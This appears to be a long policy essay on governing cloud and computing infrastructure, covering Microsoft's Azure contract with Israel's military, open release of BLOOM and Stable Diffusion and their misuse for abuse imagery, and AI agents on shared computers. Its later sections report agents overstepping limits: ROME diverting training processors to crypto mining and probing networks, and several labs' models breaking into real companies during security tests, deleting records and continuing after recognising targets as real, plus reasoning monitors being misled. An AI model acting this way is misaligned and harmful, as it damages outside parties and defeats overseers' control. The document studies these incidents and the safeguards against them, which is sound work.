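Outsiders have little evidence for judging whether the reforms are working. Microsoft published its own summary instead of Covington's report and did not say how many contracts it would re-examine. In May, the Electronic Frontier Foundation credited Microsoft with acting when its competitors had not, but wanted the company to explain its findings and identify the suspended services. The foundation had joined Amnesty International and three other groups in a letter, announced in Access Now's *Microsoft*, asking for the findings to be published. No Azure for Apartheid rejected the investigation altogether, according to HG's *No Azure for Apartheid call out Microsoft ‘sham’ investigation* (2026).

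Covington was a sensible choice for gathering facts quickly, because Microsoft could give the firm access to confidential records. But Microsoft chose the firm, instructed it and decided what to publish. A regulator, or an auditor whose findings Microsoft had agreed in advance to publish, would give outsiders more reason to trust the result.

### Who had foreseen this use

Microsoft already knew about this kind of harm. Smith wrote that the company had insisted for more than two decades that it did not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians. In May 2025, Microsoft described its terms more generally, saying they forbade uses that harm people or affect them in ways the law prohibits, but in August it said its standard terms ruled out the use the Guardian had reported.

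This description was specific enough to guide a precaution. When a military intelligence agency asks for a segregated area with vast storage, a reviewer who has read the ban can ask whose data the agency will keep there. Microsoft had an opportunity to ask when, according to the leaked documents, Unit 8200 said it intended to move up to 70% of its data to Azure, including secret and top secret material. It had another by 2023, when the unit's leaders hoped to increase the amount tenfold over the next few years.

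Israeli government lawyers had also foreseen that a foreign provider might have to stop serving Israel's military because of how the military treated Palestinians. +972 Magazine reported that in 2022, lawyers at the Justice Ministry warned that human rights laws in Europe might lead to court orders restricting cloud services to Israel. The restriction eventually came from Microsoft rather than a court.

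It is less clear who at Microsoft knew. One intelligence source said that executives at the Israeli subsidiary were not supposed to learn exactly what the data were, but could easily have guessed, because the unit had told them it was running out of space for audio files. The documents summarising the 2021 meeting do not mention Palestinians. This is consistent with Microsoft's claim that its leaders thought the subject was security, but also with everyone present preferring not to discuss the purpose. The evidence suggests that the use was foreseen and that the company failed to prevent it, but does not show whether headquarters ignored the danger or local staff withheld information about it.

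Microsoft also had a financial reason not to examine closely how the unit used its services. Internal documents from 2023 included an estimate that the partnership would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years. In the formula for expected harm, *h* should include the damage to everyone affected. A company that counts only its own losses would leave out nearly all the harm to the people whose calls the unit recorded, until employees, investors or regulators caused the company to lose money over that harm too.

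### Making providers identify their customers

Researchers had already proposed giving cloud companies a formal role in preventing misuse. Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argued that governments can regulate computing more easily than data or algorithms because large data centres are hard to hide, providers can deny access to their chips, chips can be counted, and only a few companies make the most advanced ones. Governments could use these features to learn who is developing powerful AI, direct resources to beneficial projects and enforce rules.

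*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a companion proposal by Heim, Fist and colleagues, proposes four jobs for cloud providers: protecting AI systems from theft, keeping records of who uses large amounts of computing, verifying some of what customers say about their work, and withdrawing service from those who break the rules. Banks have similar duties to identify customers and report suspicious payments. Sastry and colleagues warned that badly designed rules could threaten privacy and concentrate power, and they wanted controls to focus on industrial-scale computing.

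The US government had begun writing an identification rule before either proposal appeared. In January 2021 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to require American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers, mainly to stop hackers from renting servers under false names. The rule the department proposed in January 2024 would require providers to collect each foreign customer's name, address, means of payment and contact details, and to make sure foreign resellers did the same. Providers would also have to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

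The reporting requirement came from President Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025. The 2021 order remained in effect, but the Commerce Department had not issued a final identification rule by the end of 2025.

This kind of rule would make it harder for customers to hide their identity, for example when a criminal rents servers under a false name or a company under sanctions uses an intermediary. In the Azure case, Microsoft already knew that its customer was Israel's Ministry of Defense. The dispute was about what the ministry was doing, which an identity check would not have shown. The reporting requirement would not have applied to storing phone calls either, because storage is not AI training.

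### Renting chips that a customer cannot buy

A customer's identity matters more under US export controls on advanced AI chips. These controls restrict sales to China, but the Commerce Department has generally not treated remote access to a chip as an export. A Chinese company that cannot buy a chip may therefore be able to rent time on one in a data centre in another country.

In May 2025 the department addressed part of this gap by warning cloud companies that they might need a licence if they knew that a customer headquartered in a country such as China would use the chips to train an AI model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which, if enacted, would give the department explicit power to control remote access as it controls exports.

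A rule that depends on what a provider knows can give the provider a reason not to find out. US export regulations reduce this incentive by counting deliberate disregard of the facts as knowledge. If Microsoft's staff in Israel had indeed been told about the audio files, a similar standard in cloud contracts would have made it harder for the company to claim it was unaware. But the export controls themselves would not have stopped the project, because they apply to particular countries and technologies. The ministry was an approved customer in a friendly country, and it mainly needed storage.

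### Computing that runs models

Most proposals for governing computing focused on training, because the largest training runs require enormous numbers of chips in a few places. Running a finished model, for example to transcribe or translate phone calls, is called inference. It can require far less computing per task and can happen almost anywhere.

Suppose the average call lasts two minutes and one AI chip transcribes speech 100 times as fast as people talk. A million calls contain about 33,000 hours of speech, so a unit that recorded a million calls an hour could transcribe them all with about 333 chips. Leading AI companies train models on tens of thousands of chips. A computing threshold low enough to catch this transcription would also cover many ordinary businesses, and storing the recordings without processing them would use hardly any computing.

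Inference, the computing a model does when people use it, has since become more important to AI policy. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argued that developers were increasingly using more of it to improve results. If this continued, rules based only on training compute would miss a growing share of what makes a system powerful. Governments could respond by regulating how companies deploy models, but providers would then need to know more about what their customers were running.

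*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines ways to check how a customer uses chips without exposing all of the customer's data. These include security features inside chips, monitoring devices attached to chips, and methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes. Much of the technology still needs development and testing, and the study is about operations with thousands of advanced chips, so it would not cover a transcription service with a few hundred. Even a perfect monitor that confirmed the chips were transcribing Arabic speech would not show whether the recordings came from a court-approved wiretap or from an entire population. In the Azure case, reporters learned the source of the calls from people who knew it.

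## Models trained on shared machines and released to everyone

Microsoft could switch off the services that Israel's military was renting, but an operator cannot withdraw an AI model once someone has trained it on the operator's computers and published the weights. BLOOM and Stable Diffusion were both trained on shared computers and released this way in 2022. Their licences prohibited certain uses, but offenders have since widely used Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of children.

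### A French supercomputer and a rented cloud

BLOOM generates text in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. It came from BigScience, a research collaboration of more than 1,200 people started by Hugging Face and French researchers in natural language processing. GENCI, a French public body, gave the project time on its Jean Zay supercomputer. Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022) report in *BLOOM* that training took about three and a half months on 384 graphics processors and used 1,082,990 processor-hours.

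Stable Diffusion generates pictures from written descriptions. Patrick Esser of the software company Runway and Robin Rombach of the University of Munich led the work, and the start-up Stability AI supplied the computing. CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, from Rombach's research group, lists 150,000 hours on Amazon's cloud, about a seventh of BLOOM's total on the same family of processors. If an operator had reviewed projects by computing power, as Heim and Anderljung proposed for NAIRR, it would have examined BLOOM more closely than Stable Diffusion.

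The projects' release documents do not mention GENCI or Amazon reviewing possible misuse. BigScience did its own review. Its participants drafted an ethical charter, which experts in ethics and law then revised. The charter committed the project to inclusivity, openness, reproducibility and responsibility. In it, BigScience conceded that it is "difficult to predict all the uses" of its work, and left the details to the licence and model card. In *Stronger Together*, Pistilli, Jernite and colleagues (2023) argue that charters seldom explain how to achieve their goals, so they need legal and technical documents to support them.

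BigScience first considered banning commercial use. According to *Social Context of LLMs* (Jernite, Talat and colleagues, 2022), it dropped the idea because commercial use was hard to define and often had little to do with the risk of harm. NSFNET's managers had struggled with the same definition thirty years earlier. BigScience instead wrote a list of forbidden uses, drawing on its members' opinions, published evidence and the draft of the EU's AI Act.

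Stable Diffusion's developers gave the model to about a thousand researchers in mid-August 2022 and to everyone on 22 August, whereas OpenAI had taken nine months over the staged release of GPT-2. But Stability AI had a large trial to learn from, in which over 10,000 testers were making 1.7 million images a day, according to its *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*. Hugging Face's legal and ethics teams also helped to prepare the release.

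### What the documents named before release

Both licences forbid illegal uses, harassment, discrimination, medical advice, and fully automated decisions that damage someone's legal rights. They also forbid using the models in policing or asylum cases, for example to predict who will commit a crime. Anyone who passes on a model, or a modified version, must impose the same restrictions on the next user.

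BigScience (2022) listed 13 forbidden uses. The Stable Diffusion licence, which Esser (2022), in *Release under CreativeML Open RAIL M License*, substituted for earlier research-only terms, was based on BigScience's but has only 11. Together with Stable Diffusion's model card, the two licences show which harms the developers had named:

| Harm | BLOOM licence | Stable Diffusion licence | Stable Diffusion model card |
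|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting or harming children | Forbidden | Forbidden | Not mentioned |
| Spreading harmful falsehoods | Forbidden | Forbidden | Named as misuse |
| Impersonating people | Forbidden | Not mentioned | Named as misuse if they do not consent |
| Concealing that a machine made the content | Forbidden | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Sexual images of real adults without their consent | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

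When yjernite invited comments in *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, a user raised "a serious concern" about the rule on machine-made content. The second licence also dropped the rule against impersonation, although an image generator makes it easier to put a real person in a false scene.

The model card lists "sexual content without consent of the people who might see it", which comes close to naming sexual images of real adults but concerns the consent of viewers rather than of the person pictured. CompVis had copied the list from the card of another image model, DALL-E Mini. The licence's ban on harming children similarly repeats BLOOM's wording. Because that wording was written for a text model, it is weak evidence that anyone had thought about pictures. The ban gave the developers grounds to object to child abuse images, but it did not describe the danger specifically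 enough to guide a precaution.

The developers had foreseen explicit images in general. They warned in the model card that the training data contained "adult material" and that products would need extra safeguards. The software came with a filter to block explicit pictures and an invisible watermark to identify pictures as machine-made. But the filter ran on the user's own computer, and Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* told users that the filter's settings "can be readily adjusted". Four days before the public release, ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022) reported that outsiders were worried about fake images of public figures and the lack of filters like those on OpenAI's DALL-E 2.

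Explicit images of real adults are therefore mostly a harm that people foresaw and did not prevent. For images of children, the documents do not show whether the developers misjudged the danger or never considered it in any detail.

### What people did with the models

There is no well-known case of serious harm from BLOOM, perhaps because of its size. Its restrictions are an unlikely explanation, since Stable Diffusion had most of the same ones. The full version of BLOOM has 176 billion weights, which fill 352 gigabytes at two bytes each, so running it takes at least five of the processors that trained it. Stable Diffusion needs less than 10 gigabytes and runs on a good home computer. But BigScience also published much smaller versions of BLOOM, and people usually can't tell which model wrote a piece of text, so some misuse has probably gone unnoticed.

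The harm from image models became visible within a year. In June 2023, *Generative ML and CSAM*, by Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff, reported that people were using open image models to make child sexual abuse material. The study was a joint project of the Stanford Internet Observatory and Thorn, a non-profit that builds technology to protect children. In a sample of online communities devoted to child abuse, photorealistic AI images made up less than 1% of the abuse files. Thorn's *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* (2024) reported that a later update still found about 1%, but that the share of the AI images that looked photorealistic had risen from 66% to 82.8%. The most popular tools were models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5, which Runway released in October 2022.

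Offenders adapt these models with existing abuse images to make new pictures of the same children. Others start from an ordinary photograph of a child. Because of these pictures, police may also spend time looking for a child who does not exist or mistake a photograph of real abuse for an artificial image.

In December 2023 the Observatory also found child abuse images in LAION-5B, the collection of web images used to train Stable Diffusion. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, compared the collection with digital fingerprints of known abuse images and detected many hundreds of matches. Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) reported that Stability AI said it had filtered the data before training and blocked unsafe requests and pictures "on our platform". Blocking on the company's platform does not affect people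 who run the model at home.

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child abuse images online and has them removed, has published more recent figures. It identified 8,029 AI-made images and videos in 2025, 14% more than in 2024, according to its *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* (2026) puts the number of videos at 3,440 in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. Pandey's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) reports that the charity found 6,310 AI-made still images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. That is 2.8 times the 2025 monthly rate. These counts depend partly on where analysts looked, and they do not show which model made each image.

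Sexual images of adults are harder to count because no equivalent body collects them. In 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory warned in *New report finds generative machine learning exacerbates online sexual exploitation* that these images were increasing too. In 2025 Will Hawkins and two colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute counted almost 35,000 downloadable model variants that each reproduce a particular person's likeness. People had downloaded them almost 15 million times, and 96% of the variants depicted women. Most were on Civitai, a site for sharing image models, and many were based on Stable Diffusion. Many of the descriptions indicated that the variants were intended for making sexual images, though not every download led to one.

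### Why the developers could not take the model back

Both licences allow the developer to restrict a user who breaks the rules, "remotely or otherwise", and to update the model electronically. But a downloaded model works without any connection to its developer, who usually does not know who has it. The copyright permission is also irrevocable, so a developer who regrets the release cannot withdraw that permission from people who have followed the rules.

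Suppose *n* people have a copy and each would, independently, share it again with probability *s* after the developer withdrew it. The chance that the model stays available is

1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ

If there are 1,000 copies of a model and each independently has a 1% chance of surviving revocation, the chance that at least one survives is about 99.996%. If each copy's chance is only 0.1%, the chance that at least one survives is still 63%. Revocation has to reach almost every copy to work, because an offender needs to find only one.

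Stable Diffusion 1.5 disappeared from Runway's page on Hugging Face in about August 2024, almost two years after its release. Two campaigners, David Evan Harris and David Willner, had contacted several of the organisations involved. Hugging Face told them it had not removed the model, so Runway probably did. Thorn found that other sites, including GitHub and Civitai, had not removed it. LAION had withdrawn its dataset in December 2023, but Thorn later found what appeared to be a copy on Hugging Face, which disabled access after Thorn reported it.

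It still helps somewhat when hosting sites remove a model. A teenager who wants to humiliate a classmate will find it harder to get, though a determined offender will look elsewhere. Removal also stops honest developers from building new products on a model with known defects. These benefits are greatest in the first days after release, when few copies exist but there is also little evidence of misuse, which is an extreme form of the Collingridge dilemma.

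### Licences and laws against the use

Many developers have adopted responsible AI licences. Responsible AI Licenses' *BigScience Open RAIL-M License* offers a general version of BLOOM's terms, and about 77,000 of the 1.8 million models on Hugging Face in June 2025 used such a licence. But no licensor seems to have sued anyone for a forbidden use of BLOOM or Stable Diffusion. The nearest precedent is *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), in which a US appeals court held that the developer of free software for model railways could use copyright law to enforce its licence conditions. Courts have yet to settle whether copyright protects model weights. A licensor would also have to find the offender, and someone willing to risk prison is unlikely to be deterred by a claim for breach of licence.

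Criminal law has more force, and the United Kingdom has gone furthest in using it. The country bans AI-made child abuse images, as well as adapting a model to make them or distributing such a model. Developing one can bring up to five years in prison, according to InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми у 2026 році* (2026), which cites the Guardian. A general-purpose model such as the original Stable Diffusion would presumably remain lawful, because its developers did not design it for abuse. The Online Safety Act 2023 made it a crime to share fake intimate images of adults without their consent, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 extended this to making them.

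In the United States, the Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of someone without consent, including AI-made ones. Since May 2026, websites that host users' content have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. In January 2026 the Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act, a bill that would let victims sue the people responsible.

Federal law also covers computer-made child abuse images that are obscene or look like photographs of real children, but the Constitution limits it. In 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed a charge of possessing obscene AI-made images at home, because the Supreme Court has held that the Constitution protects private possession of obscene material there. Prosecutors, who accused the defendant of using Stable Diffusion, appealed the dismissal. The defendant still faced charges of producing and distributing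 the images.

The European Union relies more on its members' criminal laws. A 2024 directive gives member states until June 2027 to make it a crime to create and publish fake sexual images of someone without their consent where this is likely to cause serious harm. The European Commission also proposed in 2024 to update the EU's rules on child abuse to cover AI-made images explicitly. In October 2026 the IWF was still urging the EU to act (IWF, 2026).

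These laws, like the supercomputing centres' rule against private gain, apply whatever the technique, but someone must still find the image and identify the person responsible. Victims can get some help even if nobody identifies that person. British children can report sexual images of themselves through Report Remove, a service that the IWF runs with the helpline Childline. It received 420 reports of suspected fakes in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025 (ESCB, 2026). Analysts can give each confirmed image a digital fingerprint, which websites use to block further copies. A newly generated image has no fingerprint until somebody reports it, so fingerprinting limits its spread but cannot stop the first person from seeing it.

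### When advance rules beat liability

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell offered a way to decide how much to rely on making people pay for harm they have caused and how much on making them take precautions beforehand. The threat of having to pay can make people careful enough without a regulator. Whether it does depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the person who causes the harm could pay for it, how likely the victim is to sue, and how much each system costs to run.

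The middle two conditions can be put in a simple formula. If someone does damage *h*, owns assets *w* and faces a probability *q* of losing a lawsuit, the expected payment is

*q* × min(*h*, *w*)

For liability to give the right incentive, the offender's expected payment should equal the harm, *h*. Suppose an offender who has only $50,000 does $1 million of damage and has a 5% chance of losing a lawsuit. The expected payment is $2,500, or 0.25% of the damage, so liability would hardly deter anyone.

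With child abuse images, offenders hide their identity, few could compensate a victim, and a child may never learn that the picture exists. Prison can punish those who cannot pay, but it does not make them easier to catch. A developer is easier to find and may have money to pay compensation. Stability AI, for example, announced $101 million in funding in 2022. However, the model's licence disclaims responsibility for damage, and Thorn noted in 2024 that developers faced no legal liability for ignoring its safety guidelines.

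Differences in knowledge are usually a reason to prefer liability to regulation, because a company knows its own product and a regulator might ban something useful by mistake. This reasoning holds for most uses of an image generator. It matters less for child abuse images, because they have no legitimate use to weigh against the harm, and the police and the Internet Watch Foundation know more about them than most developers do.

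Cost is the main argument against advance rules, as it was against reviewing every NAIRR project. Reviewing all 1.8 million models on Hugging Face at $1,000 each would cost $1.8 billion, whereas courts only need to deal with cases of harm. A narrow rule would cost far less. It could require developers of image models to check their training data for known abuse images, exclude sexual material if the data also includes pictures of children, and test the model before release. IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* calls for a legal duty to make AI products "safe by design" and a ban on apps that digitally undress people.

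Shavell's conditions thus favour narrow advance rules against child abuse images and, to a lesser extent, sexual images of adults, whose makers are also hard to trace. They favour liability for many of the other uses the licences forbid. For example, an insurer that used BLOOM to discriminate against customers would be easy to find and have assets to pay damages, and its customers would have a reason to sue. Shavell expected a combination of advance rules and liability to work best in many cases, and that seems right here.

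Two difficulties remain. The first is that testing whether a model can produce child abuse images may itself be a crime. Most American institutions are not even allowed to view such material to confirm a match, according to an entry in the AI Incident Database. In November 2025 the British government proposed to let authorised organisations run these tests. The second is that hobbyists can add back what a careful developer left out. Thorn thought that better practice by Stable Diffusion's original developers would have had limited effect unless the people who adapted the model were equally careful. Advance rules would therefore also have to cover the sites that host models, which are fewer and easier to find than hobbyists.

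### The case for open release

Open release has benefits too, so the abuse of Stable Diffusion does not settle whether developers should publish their models. Stability AI (2023) told Congress that open release lets developers adapt a model freely and build new applications. Research also benefits considerably. Le Scao and colleagues observed that the cost and secrecy of large language models had excluded most researchers from developing them, and that most models were trained mainly on English text. BLOOM gave speakers of dozens of other languages a model they could examine.

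Openness also helped expose the harm, because LAION had made LAION-5B public and Thiel could search it. Outsiders cannot check a company's secret training data in the same way, so finding abuse images in an open dataset is poor evidence that closed datasets are cleaner.

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) weighed these arguments in July 2024 and advised the government to monitor open models rather than restrict them for now. *Uncertainty in Future Risks and Benefits*, a chapter of NTIA's report, concludes that AI was changing too quickly to tell whether open models added more risk than benefit overall. It adds that technical tests "cannot anticipate the many ways that a model might be used". NTIA expected openness to increase both good and bad surprises, as Zittrain's account of generativity would suggest.

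American policy has since moved further towards openness. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order that commissioned the report, and in July the administration's AI Action Plan encouraged companies to release open models. In August OpenAI published the weights of two language models far more capable than GPT-2. Meanwhile the IWF's counts have risen sharply.

NTIA's advice was reasonable for open models in general, since a broad restriction would have given up large benefits to prevent harms nobody could yet measure. It was less suitable for child abuse images, where the evidence was already strong by 2024 and a narrow precaution would have hardly hindered legitimate users. Nobody can recall a model once people have copied it, so the value of monitoring depends on whether developers and governments use what they learn before the next release.

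## When the user is an AI agent

The laws against misusing Stable Diffusion apply to people, and so do the rules for using shared computers. The Texas Advanced Computing Center (TACC), which will help run NAIRR's new operations centre, defines a user as an "individual" with access to its machines. Each user proves their identity, holds one account and accepts the rules every year. TACC can cut off anyone who breaks the rules, delete their data or report them to their employer, and the worst cases can end in court.

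By 2026 many of these users were using AI agents for part of their work. An agent is a language model connected to tools such as a command line. The model writes a command, software runs it and returns the result, and the model chooses its next step. A person sets the task but may never look at the steps. The operators of LUMI, a European supercomputer in Finland, report that agents have become popular there for writing code. A computing centre can stop an agent but can't report it to an employer or take it to court.

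### A training run that mined cryptocurrency

A team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba built ROME, an agent for programming and other multi-step tasks. The team trained it partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, software scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Each attempt ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain the agent's actions. The system could run tens of thousands of sandboxes at once, far too many for people to watch.

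Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers, according to the team's technical report, *Let It Flow* (2025). Some of the traffic was probing Alibaba's internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a configuration error or an outside intruder, but the alerts recurred at irregular intervals over several training runs. Engineers then compared the alert times with the training logs and found that ROME had started the commands responsible during episodes in which it was running code. It had diverted processors from training to mining and had opened a connection to an outside computer that could have allowed remote access. Neither action was requested in its tasks or needed to complete them.

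The account gives no figures for the coins mined or the computing time lost, and it does not identify who would have received the coins. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* notes that the trigger for the mining remains unclear. The logs make an ordinary break-in unlikely, but they don't rule out that someone hid instructions in the material ROME was working on. The team called the behaviour a side effect of training but did not show how mining could have raised ROME's score.

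The firewall caught the mining by its traffic pattern, which is much the same whether a person or an agent starts the program. Afterwards, the team went through its logs and sorted the unsafe behaviour into categories. It then built training tasks with traps, such as a programming job in which changing a protected system file looks like a shortcut, and trained the model on examples that avoided them. The team also tightened ROME's restrictions, according to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026). In its account, the team does not say whether the violations stopped.

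### Security tests that reached real companies

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from a closed test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. Two days later Anthropic began searching its own records for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 test runs, Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organisations. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found another such run from January. Anthropic reported in September that a search of about 481 million transcripts had found no other cases as serious.

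All seven runs were exercises built by Irregular, a testing company. In each, the model had to break into a fictional organisation's computers to find a hidden piece of information. According to the instructions, Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

Irregular's tests caused similar incidents elsewhere. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reported Meta's confirmation on 5 August. Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026) reported that Google confirmed three cases on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal reported them.

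| Model | Runs | What it did outside the test | What it did when the systems appeared to be real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (early version) | 1 | Entered outside systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic had not yet studied this in depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Copied data from a company that shared the fictional target's name, and deleted records | Identified the company as real but continued |
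| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Continued, while describing its surroundings as simulated |
| Anthropic's internal research model | 1 | Scanned about 9,000 targets and entered one company's application | Stopped |
| Google's Gemini | 3 | Entered protected systems at three companies | Stopped |
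| Meta's Muse Spark | Not disclosed | Entered another company's systems | Not disclosed |

The two organisations that Anthropic reached in July had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic had missed them too, because it generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts. A random 1% sample would have had only a 7% chance of including at least one of the seven runs, and a 10% sample would have had a 52% chance. Each run involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, so an alarm during the run could have prevented much of the harm.

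### The model's conduct and the operator's error

At first Anthropic mostly blamed the set-up, and in July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (the degree to which a model behaves as its developers intend). That judgement relied heavily on Claude's written reasoning, in which Claude repeatedly referred to the internet as a simulation.

By September Anthropic had tested whether the reasoning explained the behaviour. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript and changed the evidence it saw. Stronger signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model that saw the same evidence without the earlier part of the run were much more likely to read it as coming from a real system.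 Anthropic concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards continuing the task and that the models were reckless about harm.

The models differed, however. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The internal research model had stopped by itself, but usually carried on when researchers restarted it.

Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports that Google did not consider Gemini's behaviour misaligned and said the incidents had caused no damage. Gemini did stop, but Anthropic's reruns show that a model may stop once and continue on most other attempts. So three runs that ended well are weak evidence of how Gemini would usually behave.

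The operators' error and the models' conduct were both necessary for the harm. The models could not have reached anyone if the network had been closed as intended, and even on the open network they would have done little damage if they had stopped at the first good sign that a target was real. Models can also misbehave without a misconfiguration. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took unauthorised actions.

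Training may explain some of this conduct. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on 80 flawed sets of tasks that it could cheat on to earn a high score. In simulations, the model then broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems. It misbehaved less before this training. Anthropic suspects that similar flaws contributed to the real incidents, but it has found no single cause.

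### Foreseen in theory, assumed away in practice

Researchers predicted this kind of behaviour long before anyone could observe it. In "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems would try to acquire resources unless their designers prevented it, because resources help with almost any goal. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) connects ROME to such warnings. The connection is plausible but unproven, since nobody has shown what ROME's mining was for. In a smaller but clearer example, Mythos 5 needed a phone number for one step of its attack and tried unsuccessfully to find money for one.

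The operators also knew of the danger in their own systems. ROME's developers called its behaviour "unanticipated", yet they wrote in the same report that their sandboxes restricted network access to limit the impact of "misbehaving or compromised agents". Anthropic had described milder forms of biased reasoning and recklessness in earlier assessments of its models. These descriptions were specific enough to guide a precaution. Both operators had used sandboxes, but they misjudged how likely the sandboxes were to fail.

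Anthropic later acknowledged that it had relied largely on "a single layer of defense". A second layer would have helped only if it did not depend on the same assumption as the first. Suppose a sandbox is open by mistake in one run in 100, and a model ignores its instructions in one run in 100. If these failures are independent, they coincide once in 10,000 runs. But Claude's instructions also relied on the assumption that the network was closed. They told the model that it had no internet access instead of telling it not to use any, so when the network was open, the instructions set no limit and gave the model a reason to treat real companies as simulated. With that shared assumption, both safeguards would fail in much closer to one run in 100.

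Irregular also missed that the fictional company's name belonged to a real company, though it normally checks for this, according to CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*. Sabin reports that the laboratories and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. Several laboratories used Irregular as their tester, so its errors affected all of them.

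*Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company, said she was surprised that the developers had not anticipated the incidents better or monitored the models in real time. Her criticism seems fair, because the models had been told to break into computers and were running without their usual safeguards against hacking. Even an operator confident in its sandbox had reason to watch what left it.

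### Closed networks and live alarms

Anthropic paused its security tests and resumed them under new rules, which it also asked outside testers to follow. Tests have no internet access by default, and testers must verify this before each one. The instructions must state which targets and actions the exercise allows, and phrase the limits as orders. Testers should also confirm that a task has a solution, because agents often look outside the exercise when it has none. An automatic monitor ends any run that exceeds its limits and alerts a person.

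Irregular argues that some tests need internet access to be realistic, because real attackers use the internet. Anthropic allows exceptions and works with the tester to decide whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of bounds.

Anthropic tested its new monitors on the past incidents. Those that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. Those that read a model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. An operator should therefore base some alarms on an agent's actions rather than its explanations, as Alibaba Cloud's firewall did.

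Limits on computing time are a cruder protection. At NSF NCAR, an American atmospheric research centre, everything an agent runs counts against its user's allocation, which limits how much computing time a runaway program can use. Such a limit would not necessarily have revealed ROME's mining, because the mining used processors already assigned to ROME's training.

Disclosure helped uncover more cases. OpenAI's report prompted Anthropic's search. Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular says it had notified all the affected laboratories by the end of the month. The public learned more slowly. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) accuses Google of keeping its incidents quiet "for months". The incidents took place in May, but if Google first learned of them from Irregular, it waited about seven weeks to disclose them.

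Anthropic has given METR access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation, initially lasting eight weeks. In an August letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure duties, rather than leaving these matters to the companies.

### New rules at research computing centres

Staff at research centres worried about agents for more ordinary reasons. In May 2026 Peter Clapham of the Sanger Institute, a British genomics centre, asked a supercomputing mailing list how others were covering the risks. In *HPC meets agentic AI tools, any advice / thoughts?* (2026), someone replied that they were "kinda terrified" of what careless users might do. They thought the main dangers were lost or damaged data and leaks to outside AI services.

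By late 2026 several high-performance computing (HPC) centres had written rules for AI agents. The strictest is the University of Arizona's *Agentic AI*, under which "AI agents may not independently create, submit, modify, or operate HPC jobs". An agent may run commands that a user has reviewed and approved. The policy prohibits unattended agents and agents that start other agents, and staff may terminate any agent that breaks the rules.

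Other centres leave more to the user. LUMI allows agents, recommends running them in a container that limits their access to files, and warns that stricter rules may follow. LUMI's *AI agent guide* always holds the user accountable, because "the agent itself cannot be held accountable." Harvard FASRC's *AI Agents on the FASRC Clusters* makes account holders responsible for their agents' actions, costs and any data they leak. At NERSC, a US Department of Energy centre, the user's responsibilities include an agent's outside network activity. Aalto University's *AI Agents on HPC* asks users to tell staff which agents they run and how, which could reveal uses that the rules don't yet cover. TACC's published policy, last revised in January 2025, does not mention agents.

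Arizona's approval rule would have stopped ROME's mining if someone had read every command, but few people could keep that up. If an agent proposes 500 commands in a day and each takes 30 seconds to check, its user spends over four hours approving them. Many users would start approving commands without reading them. The ban on unattended agents also rules out useful work, such as repeating an experiment overnight with different settings. LUMI's approach burdens honest users less, but it works only if the container is as closed as the user believes.

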